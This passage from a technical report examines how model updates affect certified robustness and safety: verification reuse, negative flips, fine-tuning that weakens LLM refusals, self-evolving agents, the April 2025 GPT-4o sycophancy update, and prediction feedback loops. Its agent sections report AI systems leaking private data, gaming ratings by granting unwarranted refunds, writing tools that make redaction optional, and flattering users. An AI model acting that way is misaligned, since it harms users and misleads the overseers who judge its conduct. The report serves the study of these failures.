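3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound *pA* on the probability that the network gives this answer on a noisy copy. The bound holds at a chosen confidence level.
4. If *pA* is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer under every perturbation smaller than the radius *R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*pA*). Otherwise, the procedure gives no certificate.

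Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and *pA* = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. If the retrained network gives the same answer on fewer of the noisy copies and *pA* falls to 0.7, the radius shrinks to about 0.26. The smoothed classifier still gives the right answer on the original image, but the certificate no longer covers a perturbation of size 0.5.

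The radius measures the total change to the image (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes). On a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows every pixel to change by about 0.003. This guarantee is useful against small deliberate changes, but a new scanner could easily alter an X-ray by much more.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't apply if the hospital runs the network once per X-ray without the noise and the vote.

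The sample size also limits the radius, for the same reason that a clean run of tests can't prove a failure rate of zero. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the formula for clean runs gives a *pA* of about 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius certifiable from this sample is about 1.9.

Unlike a random test, recertification doesn't require new patients, because the provider can make as many noisy copies as it likes, but it does take computing time. Certifying a modified version of a standard image network from scratch on 500 photographs took Ugare and colleagues between 28 and 54 hours for the two levels of robustness they reported. For either a proof or a smoothing certificate, the provider still needs a random sample of patients to estimate what share of future X-rays would qualify.

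### Reusing a proof after an update

The old proof doesn't automatically apply to the updated network, but much of the work behind it may still be useful. Cheng and Yan reuse the ranges that the verifier calculated for each layer. Suppose the old proof showed that layer 3 sends every value in its input range into a certain output range, which is safe for the layers above. If the retrained layer 3 still sends those values into that output range, that step of the proof holds. When every layer passes this check, the new network has the property too. Each check involves only one layer, so they can all run at the same time.

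They tried the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that followed a track using a camera. They fine-tuned its network four times, each time starting from the previous version, and verified only the layers after the image-processing part because the tools couldn't handle the whole network. Rechecking took between 4% and 9% of the original time in three cases and 38% in the fourth. These figures count only the slowest of the parallel checks.

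The method also helps when a locked network receives inputs outside the range that the proof covered, as might happen when the hospital buys a new scanner. In the car experiment, extending a proof to a wider input range took at most 5.3% of the time the original proof took. But if the first layer fails its check, the provider may have to verify the whole network again.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reuse the search instead. Their tool, IVAN, records which neurons the verifier split when it examined the old network, discards the splits that helped little, and starts on the new network with the rest. The old record only guides the search, and IVAN still checks every remaining case with the new weights, so a poor guide slows verification without making the answer wrong.

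For networks compressed by storing their weights at lower precision, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again on image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. When every weight was instead changed randomly by 2%, IVAN was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast. With 10% changes, it was slower than starting again on four of the five networks.

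The paper also derives how much the last layer can change, with the other layers fixed, while an old proof still holds. The permitted change is proportional to the margin by which the old proof succeeded, and it shrinks as the values entering that layer grow. In the toy example, retraining lowered the worst score by 0.6, more than the margin of 0.5. A provider that expects to update its model therefore has reason to want proofs with large margins.

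Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, allow for updates in advance by verifying a network whose weights are intervals, such as 2.8 to 3.2 in place of 3. The result holds as long as the updated weights stay within their intervals. Wider intervals tolerate larger updates but make the calculation less precise, and beyond some width the verifier can't prove the property.

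Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, go further and use the proof to restrict the update. They compute a connected region of parameter settings that all provably meet a given specification. If training produces a setting outside the region, they move it back in, so the guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update. In their benchmarks, the method preserved a model's old abilities at least as well as techniques that offer no guarantee. For a provider that updates monthly, this seems the most promising of these approaches because the proof is completed before the update. The drawback is that the best new version may lie outside the region.

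Other recent work has mostly made the search faster:

- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, start with the parts of the old search where a violation seems most likely. On 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks, their tool matched IVAN when the property still held and was clearly faster when it had failed. This suits a provider that wants to reject a bad update quickly.
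- Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, extract from the old proof the smallest sets of conditions that contradict each other, then check whether they still do so in the new network. After a reduction in precision, at least 90% of these pieces remained valid in every case, and verification was about 14 times as fast as with the same solver starting afresh. After they removed a fifth of the connections from other small networks, the average gain was about 9 times, but in a sixth of cases less than a fifth of the pieces survived. On three problems reuse was much slower than a fresh start.

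Some of the newest methods don't help with updates. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes verification up to 1.9 times as fast by carrying over combinations of neuron states already ruled out from one verification question to the next. But the proof that this is valid requires both questions to concern the same network. Das and colleagues studied templates, which are stored ranges at a middle layer that the verifier has already shown to be safe. How often a new problem fitted inside a template varied widely with the network and its training, and using templates could slow verification down. Their tool, which skips templates when they seem unlikely to help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as the earlier template method.

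Most of these experiments concern compression, which is meant to leave a network's behaviour unchanged, whereas monthly retraining is meant to change it. The methods above have a fair chance of helping if the provider fine-tunes last month's weights gently, but probably won't help if it trains from scratch. Nessler and colleagues note that small differences in how training begins can lead to a very different model, so a neuron in the new network may be unrelated to the one in the same position in the old network.

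### Measuring how often two versions disagree

Smoothing certificates avoid that difficulty because they depend on a network's answers, not its weights. Ugare and colleagues estimate an upper bound ζ on how often the old and new networks disagree on noisy copies of the same image. In the worst case, every disagreement takes a vote from the leading answer, so the new radius is at least σ × Φ⁻¹(*pA* − ζ).

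With σ = 0.5 and *pA* = 0.9, a 1% bound on disagreement (ζ = 0.01) only reduces the certified radius from 0.64 to 0.61. A 20% bound reduces it to 0.26, and a 40% bound reduces it to zero, which leaves no certificate.

The method saves time because estimating a proportion takes fewer samples when it is close to zero than when it is near a half. Estimating a proportion to within half a percentage point at 99% confidence takes about 41,500 samples if the true value is 5%, but 216,900 if it is 50%. For networks compressed to 8-bit precision, the average ζ was below 0.01, and recertification was up to 4.1 times as fast as starting again. Removing a fifth of the weights caused more disagreement. On the largest network, recertification then saved no meaningful time, and in two of three settings it was slower than starting again.

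A provider that reuses certificates month after month should compare each version with the one it originally certified. If it compares each version only with the previous one, it has to add up the bounds. Twelve updates with a ζ of 0.01 each would reduce the radius from 0.64 to 0.39, and the chance that at least one of the estimates is wrong would also grow.

The same reasoning works for ordinary tests. A new version can fail on an X-ray only if the old version also failed on it or the two versions gave different answers. The new failure rate is therefore at most the old rate plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement doesn't require a diagnosis, so the provider can run both versions on 10,000 recent X-rays. If they differ on 1%, radiologists need to look at only those 100. The old failure rate must still be valid for current patients, and it may not be if the hospital has changed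 its scanner since the original test.

### When the provider believes the new version is better

Providers rarely release a version they expect to be worse. It seems wasteful to treat each one as a complete unknown when its predecessor did well and the engineers have tried to improve on it. Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao address this problem for conventional safety-critical software in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020).

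Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old version's failure rate is below 0.1%, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. If nothing is known about how the two doubts are related, the assessor can be only 85% sure that the new version's failure rate is below 0.1%. Unless separate evidence supports the new version, confidence in it can't be much higher than confidence that it is no worse than the old one, even if the old one ran for a long time without trouble.

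Fresh tests can close the gap, and a favourable belief reduces the number needed. Suppose the assessor thinks the new version's failure rate is either at most 0.01% or at least 0.1%, with nothing in between, and wants to be 95% sure that it is the lower one. By Bayes' rule, which revises a belief in proportion to how well each possibility predicts the evidence, the number of tests without a failure depends on the starting belief:

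| Initial belief that the new version has the lower failure rate | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The weakness of the approach, shown in the last row, is that an assessor who starts out confident enough doesn't need to test anything. The savings also depend on assuming that the true failure rate isn't between the two values. If the lower rate is 0.09% instead of 0.01%, an assessor who starts out 90% confident needs about 7,500 clean tests, because a version just below the limit behaves almost the same as one just above it.

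The initial belief therefore needs its own evidence, which naturally comes from the provider's record with earlier updates. The formula for clean runs applies here too, with updates in place of X-rays. If none of the last twelve monthly updates made the classifier worse, the provider can claim, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than 22% of its updates do so. Getting that figure below 10% takes 29 updates without a bad one, and getting it below 5% takes 59, or nearly five years of monthly releases. This assumes that the provider keeps the same training process and that its updates are independent. The provider must also have tested every earlier update properly, to know that it was harmless, before it can use the record to justify testing the next one less.

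## How updates change robustness: the measured effects

A provider needs years of carefully tested releases to learn from its own record how often its updates do harm. Published experiments provide a quicker but rougher estimate. In most of them, an update that improved average performance also broke something that used to work.

### New failures behind a better average

When a new version gets a case wrong that the old version got right, researchers call it a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases where this happens. Suppose the hospital compares two versions of its classifier on 10,000 X-rays. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, while 2% of cases newly fail:

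| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new version corrects 300 old mistakes and makes 200 new ones. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a second measure, the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips, meaning cases the old version got right. Here that share is half. Radiologists who have learned where the old version tends to go wrong won't be looking out for those 200 new mistakes.

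The accuracy figures alone are consistent with any number of negative flips from zero to 400. They also don't show which patients the new version newly misdiagnoses. If enough of the 200 new failures are missed cases of tuberculosis, recall can fall sharply even though accuracy improves.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in real updates to language models that anyone can download. They report flips as a share of the answers the old version got right, so their percentages are higher than a share of all cases would be. Some of their results:

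| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Harder mathematics | +23.6 points | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple choice | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Multiple choice | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |

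The multiple-choice figures probably overstate the problem. The old models got fewer than half of those questions right, some presumably by luck, and an updated model can easily miss a question that the old one guessed correctly. All of the models are also small, and the newest dates from April 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to predict which answers would flip, using signals such as the new model's confidence or the distance between the two versions' outputs. No signal worked best for every task and every update. They also tried sending the riskiest-looking 10% of requests back to the old version. This clearly raised accuracy in only one of the three reported cases, by 1.8 points. The benefit was limited because returning to the old version also brought back its mistakes.

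### Losing robustness while accuracy improves

Adversarial robustness can flip in the same way. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) treated each of seven published image classifiers, all trained to resist attack, as a possible replacement for each of the others. For each of 2,000 test images, they searched for a change that would mislead a classifier without altering any pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range.

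Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, for roughly 2% to 6% of all test images the old classifier had withstood the attack and the new one did not. In one pair, the share of images on which the attack succeeded fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net gain of 18 images, so the replacement would have passed a threshold on average robustness. Yet the attack succeeded on 126 images where it had failed against the old classifier, and failed on 144 where it had succeeded.

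Angioni and colleagues then tried an existing remedy for ordinary negative flips, which fine-tunes the new classifier on unaltered images and rewards it for matching the old one where the old one was right. For the same pair, the error rate on unaltered images fell from 12.89% to 6.77%, and negative flips fell from 3.34% to 1.20%. But the attack now succeeded on 66.10% of images, which a provider that measured only accuracy would have missed.

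Their own method puts attacked images into the training data and penalises the loss of old robustness. Over ten replacements, it left average robustness almost unchanged (0.29 points worse) and reduced the new vulnerabilities that a plain replacement brings by only 0.18 points. It avoided most of the damage that the other remedy caused.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The severe loss of robustness in that experiment looks like catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned earlier. Each training step adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its error on the current examples. Older abilities depend on the same parameters, and the measured error doesn't reflect damage to those abilities unless the training examples exercise them. If the hospital opened a children's ward and the provider retrained the classifier only on children's X-rays, the classifier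 could get steadily better at reading those while losing its ability to read adults' X-rays.

This damage seems to be worse than random changes of the same size would cause. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) compares training on a new task to an attack on knowledge of the old one. The updates tend to line up with directions in which old-task error rises sharply, and updates without this alignment did not cause the same large losses. One remedy, gradient projection, removes the part of each update that would interfere with old tasks, but it addresses only one of the two sources of alignment the paper identifies.

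Continual training can preserve adversarial robustness if it is designed to do so. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) adds three components to training, one of which makes the network respond more smoothly to small changes in its input. In most of its experiments, robustness improved, ordinary performance held steady or rose, and the network forgot less of its earlier tasks.

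The simplest protection is to keep the old data and retrain on everything. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of medical AI, describes a study of hospital records in which retraining on the full history was more robust than incremental updates on recent data alone. But full retraining doesn't prevent negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found a high rate of them even when the new model trained on all the old data plus some more. Keeping the old data addresses one cause of regression, but a provider still needs to compare the two versions case by case.

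### Fine-tuning and the safety behaviour of language models

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. Customers then often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for their own purpose. Studies from 2023 onward found that fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful.

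Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how reliably this happens. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of ordinary questions and answers from which earlier researchers had removed anything about safety. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. Then they gave each model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

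The share of requests the models fulfilled rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the rise depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through one dataset, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests across seeds. A safety score for one fine-tuned model is therefore poor evidence about another, even if the provider used the same data and settings for both.

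The team also tested whether forgetting could explain the loss. They kept the questions but replaced the human answers with the Llama model's own, so the model had little new to learn. Fine-tuning on these answers caused a much smaller loss. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the new content or its format rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

Other research suggests why safety behaviour is so easy to lose. According to the studies summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training mainly affects the first few words of a response and involves a small part of the network's parameters. A fairly small update that changes those parameters can therefore weaken safety behaviour a lot.

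The loss can also be hard to notice. In *SPQR* (2025), fine-tuned models often followed prompts at least as well as before, while harmful behaviour returned. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that process sound.

Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medically fine-tuned versions of several models with the originals. The UltraMedical family became consistently safer, while three others became less safe. Medical fine-tuning had no significant safety benefit overall, so a hospital can't assume that a model with better medical knowledge also refuses dangerous instructions more reliably.

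Several defences try to restrict what fine-tuning can change:

- **SafeLoRA** uses the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training to define a set of safe directions. If a fine-tuning update departs too far from these, the method replaces it with the part that lies along them. As *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains, this takes no extra data or training.
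- **A limit on individual losses.** Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, cap the fraction of safety examples on which the model may get worse by more than a set amount. Their method outperformed existing defences across three tasks and three models.

The second approach is particularly relevant to standards because it limits something close to a negative flip rate during training. A rule about average safety would let a model become much worse on a few dangerous requests if it improved slightly on many others.

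### Agents that change their memory, instructions and tools

An agent's behaviour can drift while its model's weights stay fixed, but the drift is hard to measure because the agent's tasks change too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on a real mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, covering the 20 months to August 2001. Violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated as the company approached collapse. They also accumulated for an assistant with no memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

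To separate the two causes, the team froze copies of the agent's memory at different stages and tested the agent on the same 40 requests with each copy. Nobody had planted anything harmful, and the team counted a violation only if the agent failed with memory, the same model did not fail without it, and the unsafe content came from the memory.

Violations generally increased as the memory grew. On two simulated workloads, a medical practice and a university registry, designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%. A design that kept only recent exchanges often stayed between 10% and 20%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose many of the requests because they had caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. With randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose as the memory grew.

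Stored preferences can have a similar effect. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or a wish to save money, and tested them in scenarios where those traits should have made no difference. The agents passed degraded settings to their tools at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. All eight models tested showed the problem, though the team had refined the scenarios to provoke it.

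Other agents rewrite their own instructions or tools. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) let a personal assistant learn from feedback on one set of tasks, then switched off its learning and compared it with a copy that had never learned. Across three models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, the agents that had learned completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the copies.

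The learning agents also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the twins failed none. These figures are misleading on their own because the researchers had searched for tests that the twin would pass and the learner would fail. Across all the candidate tests from that search, the learners failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, although the search was still designed to find failures. One agent had written itself a tool that made hiding sensitive details optional, when it should have been the default.

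How quickly an agent changes affects how often it needs testing. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a gradual loss of safety in models that trained on their own data. A customer-service agent with a growing memory, by contrast, behaved well for about 50 rounds and then deteriorated abruptly. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. The simulation was small, with ten test queries, but a monthly test could easily miss such a change for weeks.

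The same team tested a coding agent that drew lessons from its past work. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after three rounds of learning. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the rate only to 66.9%. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), researchers have reported safety losses from changes to models, memory, tools and workflows, nearly all in text and code.

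An agent's own judgment that an update helped is weak evidence that it did. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o went through 101 rounds of changes that it judged to be improvements. A blind judge compared the old and new versions at 20 of those rounds and couldn't tell them apart at any of them. The judge rated GPT-5.1's changes as worse more often than better. The models kept using the vocabulary of their original values, so a test of the values they stated would not have detected a problem.

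*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that if an agent can also revise the process that selects its updates, any guarantee about the old process needs to be rechecked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of an update in public use involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through testing.

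The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

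Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small group of users who got the new version with those of other users, and the small group seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy.

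Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective warnings. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It considered this a safety problem, partly because of the possible effects on users' mental health. To limit the harm, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

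OpenAI then announced changes to its procedures:

- Problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the deployment process.
- Hand testing carries more weight in the final decision, and some updates go first to volunteers who agree to try them early.
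- OpenAI will improve its automated evaluations and A/B tests, and check more closely whether models follow its written principles.
- It will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became. OpenAI acknowledges that its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test enforced this. The people who noticed something wrong also had no agreed way to stop the launch.

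### What happens to models that stay the same

Forbidding updates after certification would not prevent decline, because a locked model also gets worse when the world around it changes. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) describes this decline as widespread, affecting even large models such as GPT-4 and Gemini on material from after their training.

*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tracked a classifier of Stack Exchange questions for 52 weeks, using a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score of a version trained only once declined gradually. With retraining every 13 weeks, the score jumped to around 0.80 each time but was generally between 0.65 and 0.70 over the year, so much of the benefit had worn off well before the next update.

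Retraining helped less in fraud detection. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the F1 score of a locked detector (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. Retrained versions scored between 6.4% and 9.5% higher than the locked one, which puts them at about 0.21 or 0.22 in the last period. A ban on updates would have prevented that improvement, but most of the decline happened even with retraining. Part of the decline may be due to fraud becoming rarer rather than the detector ageing, since a high F1 score is generally harder to reach when cases are rarer.

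In medicine, the harm from a ban could be more serious. The review of medical AI mentioned earlier cites simulations of the sudden changes COVID-19 brought to hospitals. In these simulations, retrained models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, outperformed locked ones.

A provider can also retrain less often. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compares several policies from 2010 to 2018. Retraining every year gave an average ranking score of 0.661 and a cost of 45 on the study's scale. Acting only when monitoring detected a significant change gave 0.641 and a cost of 12, and required one full retraining and two smaller corrections.

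*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the choice as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the mistakes an ageing model makes. For the hospital's provider, that cost includes the fresh X-rays needed to test each version, so two well-timed updates a year would need only a sixth as many as monthly updates. The hospital would have to accept somewhat older models between updates, and the provider would have to notice in time when one had begun to fail.

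## Learning from the system's own outputs and from its users

A provider that times its updates well can still train on misleading data. Once a system is in use, its decisions affect what people do and notice, and therefore what goes into the records. The provider trains the next version on those records, and that version makes the next round of decisions.

In the hospital, radiologists look first and most carefully at the X-rays that the classifier marks. They read unmarked X-rays more quickly, so they are more likely to overlook tuberculosis in one and record the patient as healthy. The next version of the classifier then learns from that record to classify similar X-rays as healthy.

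Suppose ten such hospitals share the classifier and together see 200 patients with tuberculosis a month. Radiologists confirm every case the classifier marks but find only half of the cases it misses. Suppose also that each patient wrongly recorded as healthy makes the next version miss one more patient than the last.

| Version | Marked | Unmarked | Wrongly recorded as healthy | True recall | Recall according to the records |
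|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 184 | 16 | 8 | 92% | 95.8% |
| First retraining | 176 | 24 | 12 | 88% | 93.6% |
| Second retraining | 164 | 36 | 18 | 82% | 90.1% |
| Third retraining | 146 | 54 | 27 | 73% | 84.4% |

Recorded recall is higher than actual recall because the records leave out the cases nobody found. After the second retraining, the classifier would pass a test based on these records that requires 90% recall, although it finds only 82% of cases. If radiologists stopped checking unmarked X-rays, recorded recall would be 100% for every version.

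The speed of the decline depends heavily on how many of the unmarked cases the radiologists find. If they found 90% instead of half, the version after the third retraining would miss about 21 patients instead of 54.

### Runaway feedback in predictive policing

Some police departments use software that decides where to send patrols based on past crime records. But officers mostly discover crimes in the places they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this feedback with an urn in which each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day the department draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

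If both areas have the same crime rate, the department never learns this. The long-run split of patrols depends on the initial records and on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, a fair split would send about 52% of patrols to B, but in the urn model all patrols eventually go to B.

Ensign and colleagues ran the model with estimated drug crime rates for the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. If patrols had been proportional to crime, 56.7% of them would have gone to the first area, but in the simulation that share converged to 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents, which the model assumes don't depend on patrols, reduced the error but didn't eliminate it.

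Ensign and colleagues propose discarding crime records in proportion to patrols. If officers go to area A 90% of the time and area B 10% of the time, the department drops 90% of the records of crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. In simulations, this brought the urn to the correct split and made PredPol, a commercial system, fluctuate around it. With equal crime rates and this 90–10 split of patrols, the department keeps only 18% of its records of discovered crimes. The correction assumes that recorded crime tracks actual crime, and they acknowledge that it may fail where this isn't true.

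### Error amplification in hospitals

In medicine, a prediction can change the outcome. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, give the example of a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. If doctors believe it and switch to palliative care, the patient may die, and the prediction looks correct. They simulated this using about 31,000 intensive-care stays in Boston. In the worst case they simulated, doctors always followed the model and every false alarm became a recorded death.

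About 10% of the patients had died. If a model gives false alarms for 20% of survivors, then for every 1,000 patients the next training set would contain 100 real deaths and 180 survivors wrongly labeled as deaths. In one experiment, the false alarm rate kept rising with further updates while the ranking score stayed flat, because the updates raised patients' scores without much changing their order.

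In the same simulations, a model trained on data up to 1997 and never updated did worse than one retrained regularly on correct outcomes, but better than one retrained on outcomes that it had itself influenced.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) named the problem and tested what makes it worse in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. Frequent updates did more damage when the provider trained only on a sliding window of recent cases, but update frequency made no significant difference when it kept all its old data. This is a problem because training on recent cases is a natural response to distribution shift. Simpler models deteriorated less, since they were less able to fit the false labels. Automated methods for finding those labels did badly, and on a set of credit data they did no better than chance.

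These simulations show how bad the problem could get but don't measure its usual severity. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) examines CHARTwatch, a model that warns of deteriorating patients at a Toronto hospital. There the loop works in the opposite direction, because a correct warning can lead to treatment that prevents the deterioration, which makes the warning look like a false alarm in the record. The study used surveys and chart reviews of 100 consecutive alerts to inform a simulation of retraining. Each retraining changed the ranking score by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time.

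One model can also contaminate the data used to train another. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions. A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents some deaths, so if a hospital later builds a model to predict death, it trains that model on altered outcomes. The provider of the second model may know nothing about the first.

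### When repeated retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In the paper's example, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a high risk of default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result from using that model. Retraining chooses the next parameters, θₜ₊₁, to minimise the average loss (a measure of error) on data from D(θₜ). Whether this process settles down depends on three quantities:

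- **ε** is how much the data can change when the parameters change.
- **β** is how strongly a change in the data or the parameters can alter the slope of the loss, which guides training.
- **γ** is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how firmly the data hold the parameters near their best setting.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is 0.5, three retrainings leave at most an eighth of the original distance. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. For example, a navigation app could send everyone down a quiet side road, retrain on data showing the side road jammed, send everyone back to the main road, and repeat the cycle.

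The theorem requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks generally don't have one, so the provider of the X-ray classifier can't rely on this guarantee.

At a stable point, the model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a provider can check whether a model is stable by examining that model alone. To show that a model is the best overall, the provider would have to compare every possible model, each on the data it would produce.

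A stable model can even be the worst one available, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove with a simple example. Take one parameter θ between −1 and 1, data z = 0.75θ, and a loss of −θz + θ²/2, where lower is better. The process goes as follows:

1. The provider starts with θ = 1, which has a loss of −0.25 in use.
2. It retrains on the resulting data and gets θ = 0.75. On those data the new version's loss is −0.28, so it looks like an improvement.
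3. Once the new version is in use, the data change, and its loss is actually −0.14.
4. Two more retrainings bring the loss in use to −0.08 and then −0.04.

Each version performs better than its predecessor on the data available before release, yet the process converges to θ = 0, where the loss is highest. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when feedback is weak enough relative to the curvature of the loss. But Miller and colleagues show that the permitted distance can be so large that every model falls within it.

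### Why tests on the same records miss the fault

Waiting for post-release data doesn't necessarily help. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that limits radiotherapy to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but those tumours respond best to radiotherapy. Without it, these patients die even sooner, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. The model's ranking score therefore stays good even though its use harms patients.

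A model can also become less accurate because it is useful. If doctors successfully treat the patients it identifies as high-risk, fewer of its predictions come true. A harmful model could therefore meet an accuracy threshold that a useful one fails.

Hospitals often try out a model first without showing its predictions to doctors. This keeps the predictions from influencing the labels, but it can't reveal error amplification because nobody acts on the predictions. Adam and colleagues suggested in 2020 that providers watch for a sudden rise after release in recorded recall, the share of recorded cases that the model had predicted. In the hospital example, if radiologists had previously read every X-ray carefully, recorded recall would jump from 92% to 95.8% on release. A monitoring team could easily mistake this for an improvement, although the classifier was the same.

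### Training on generated data

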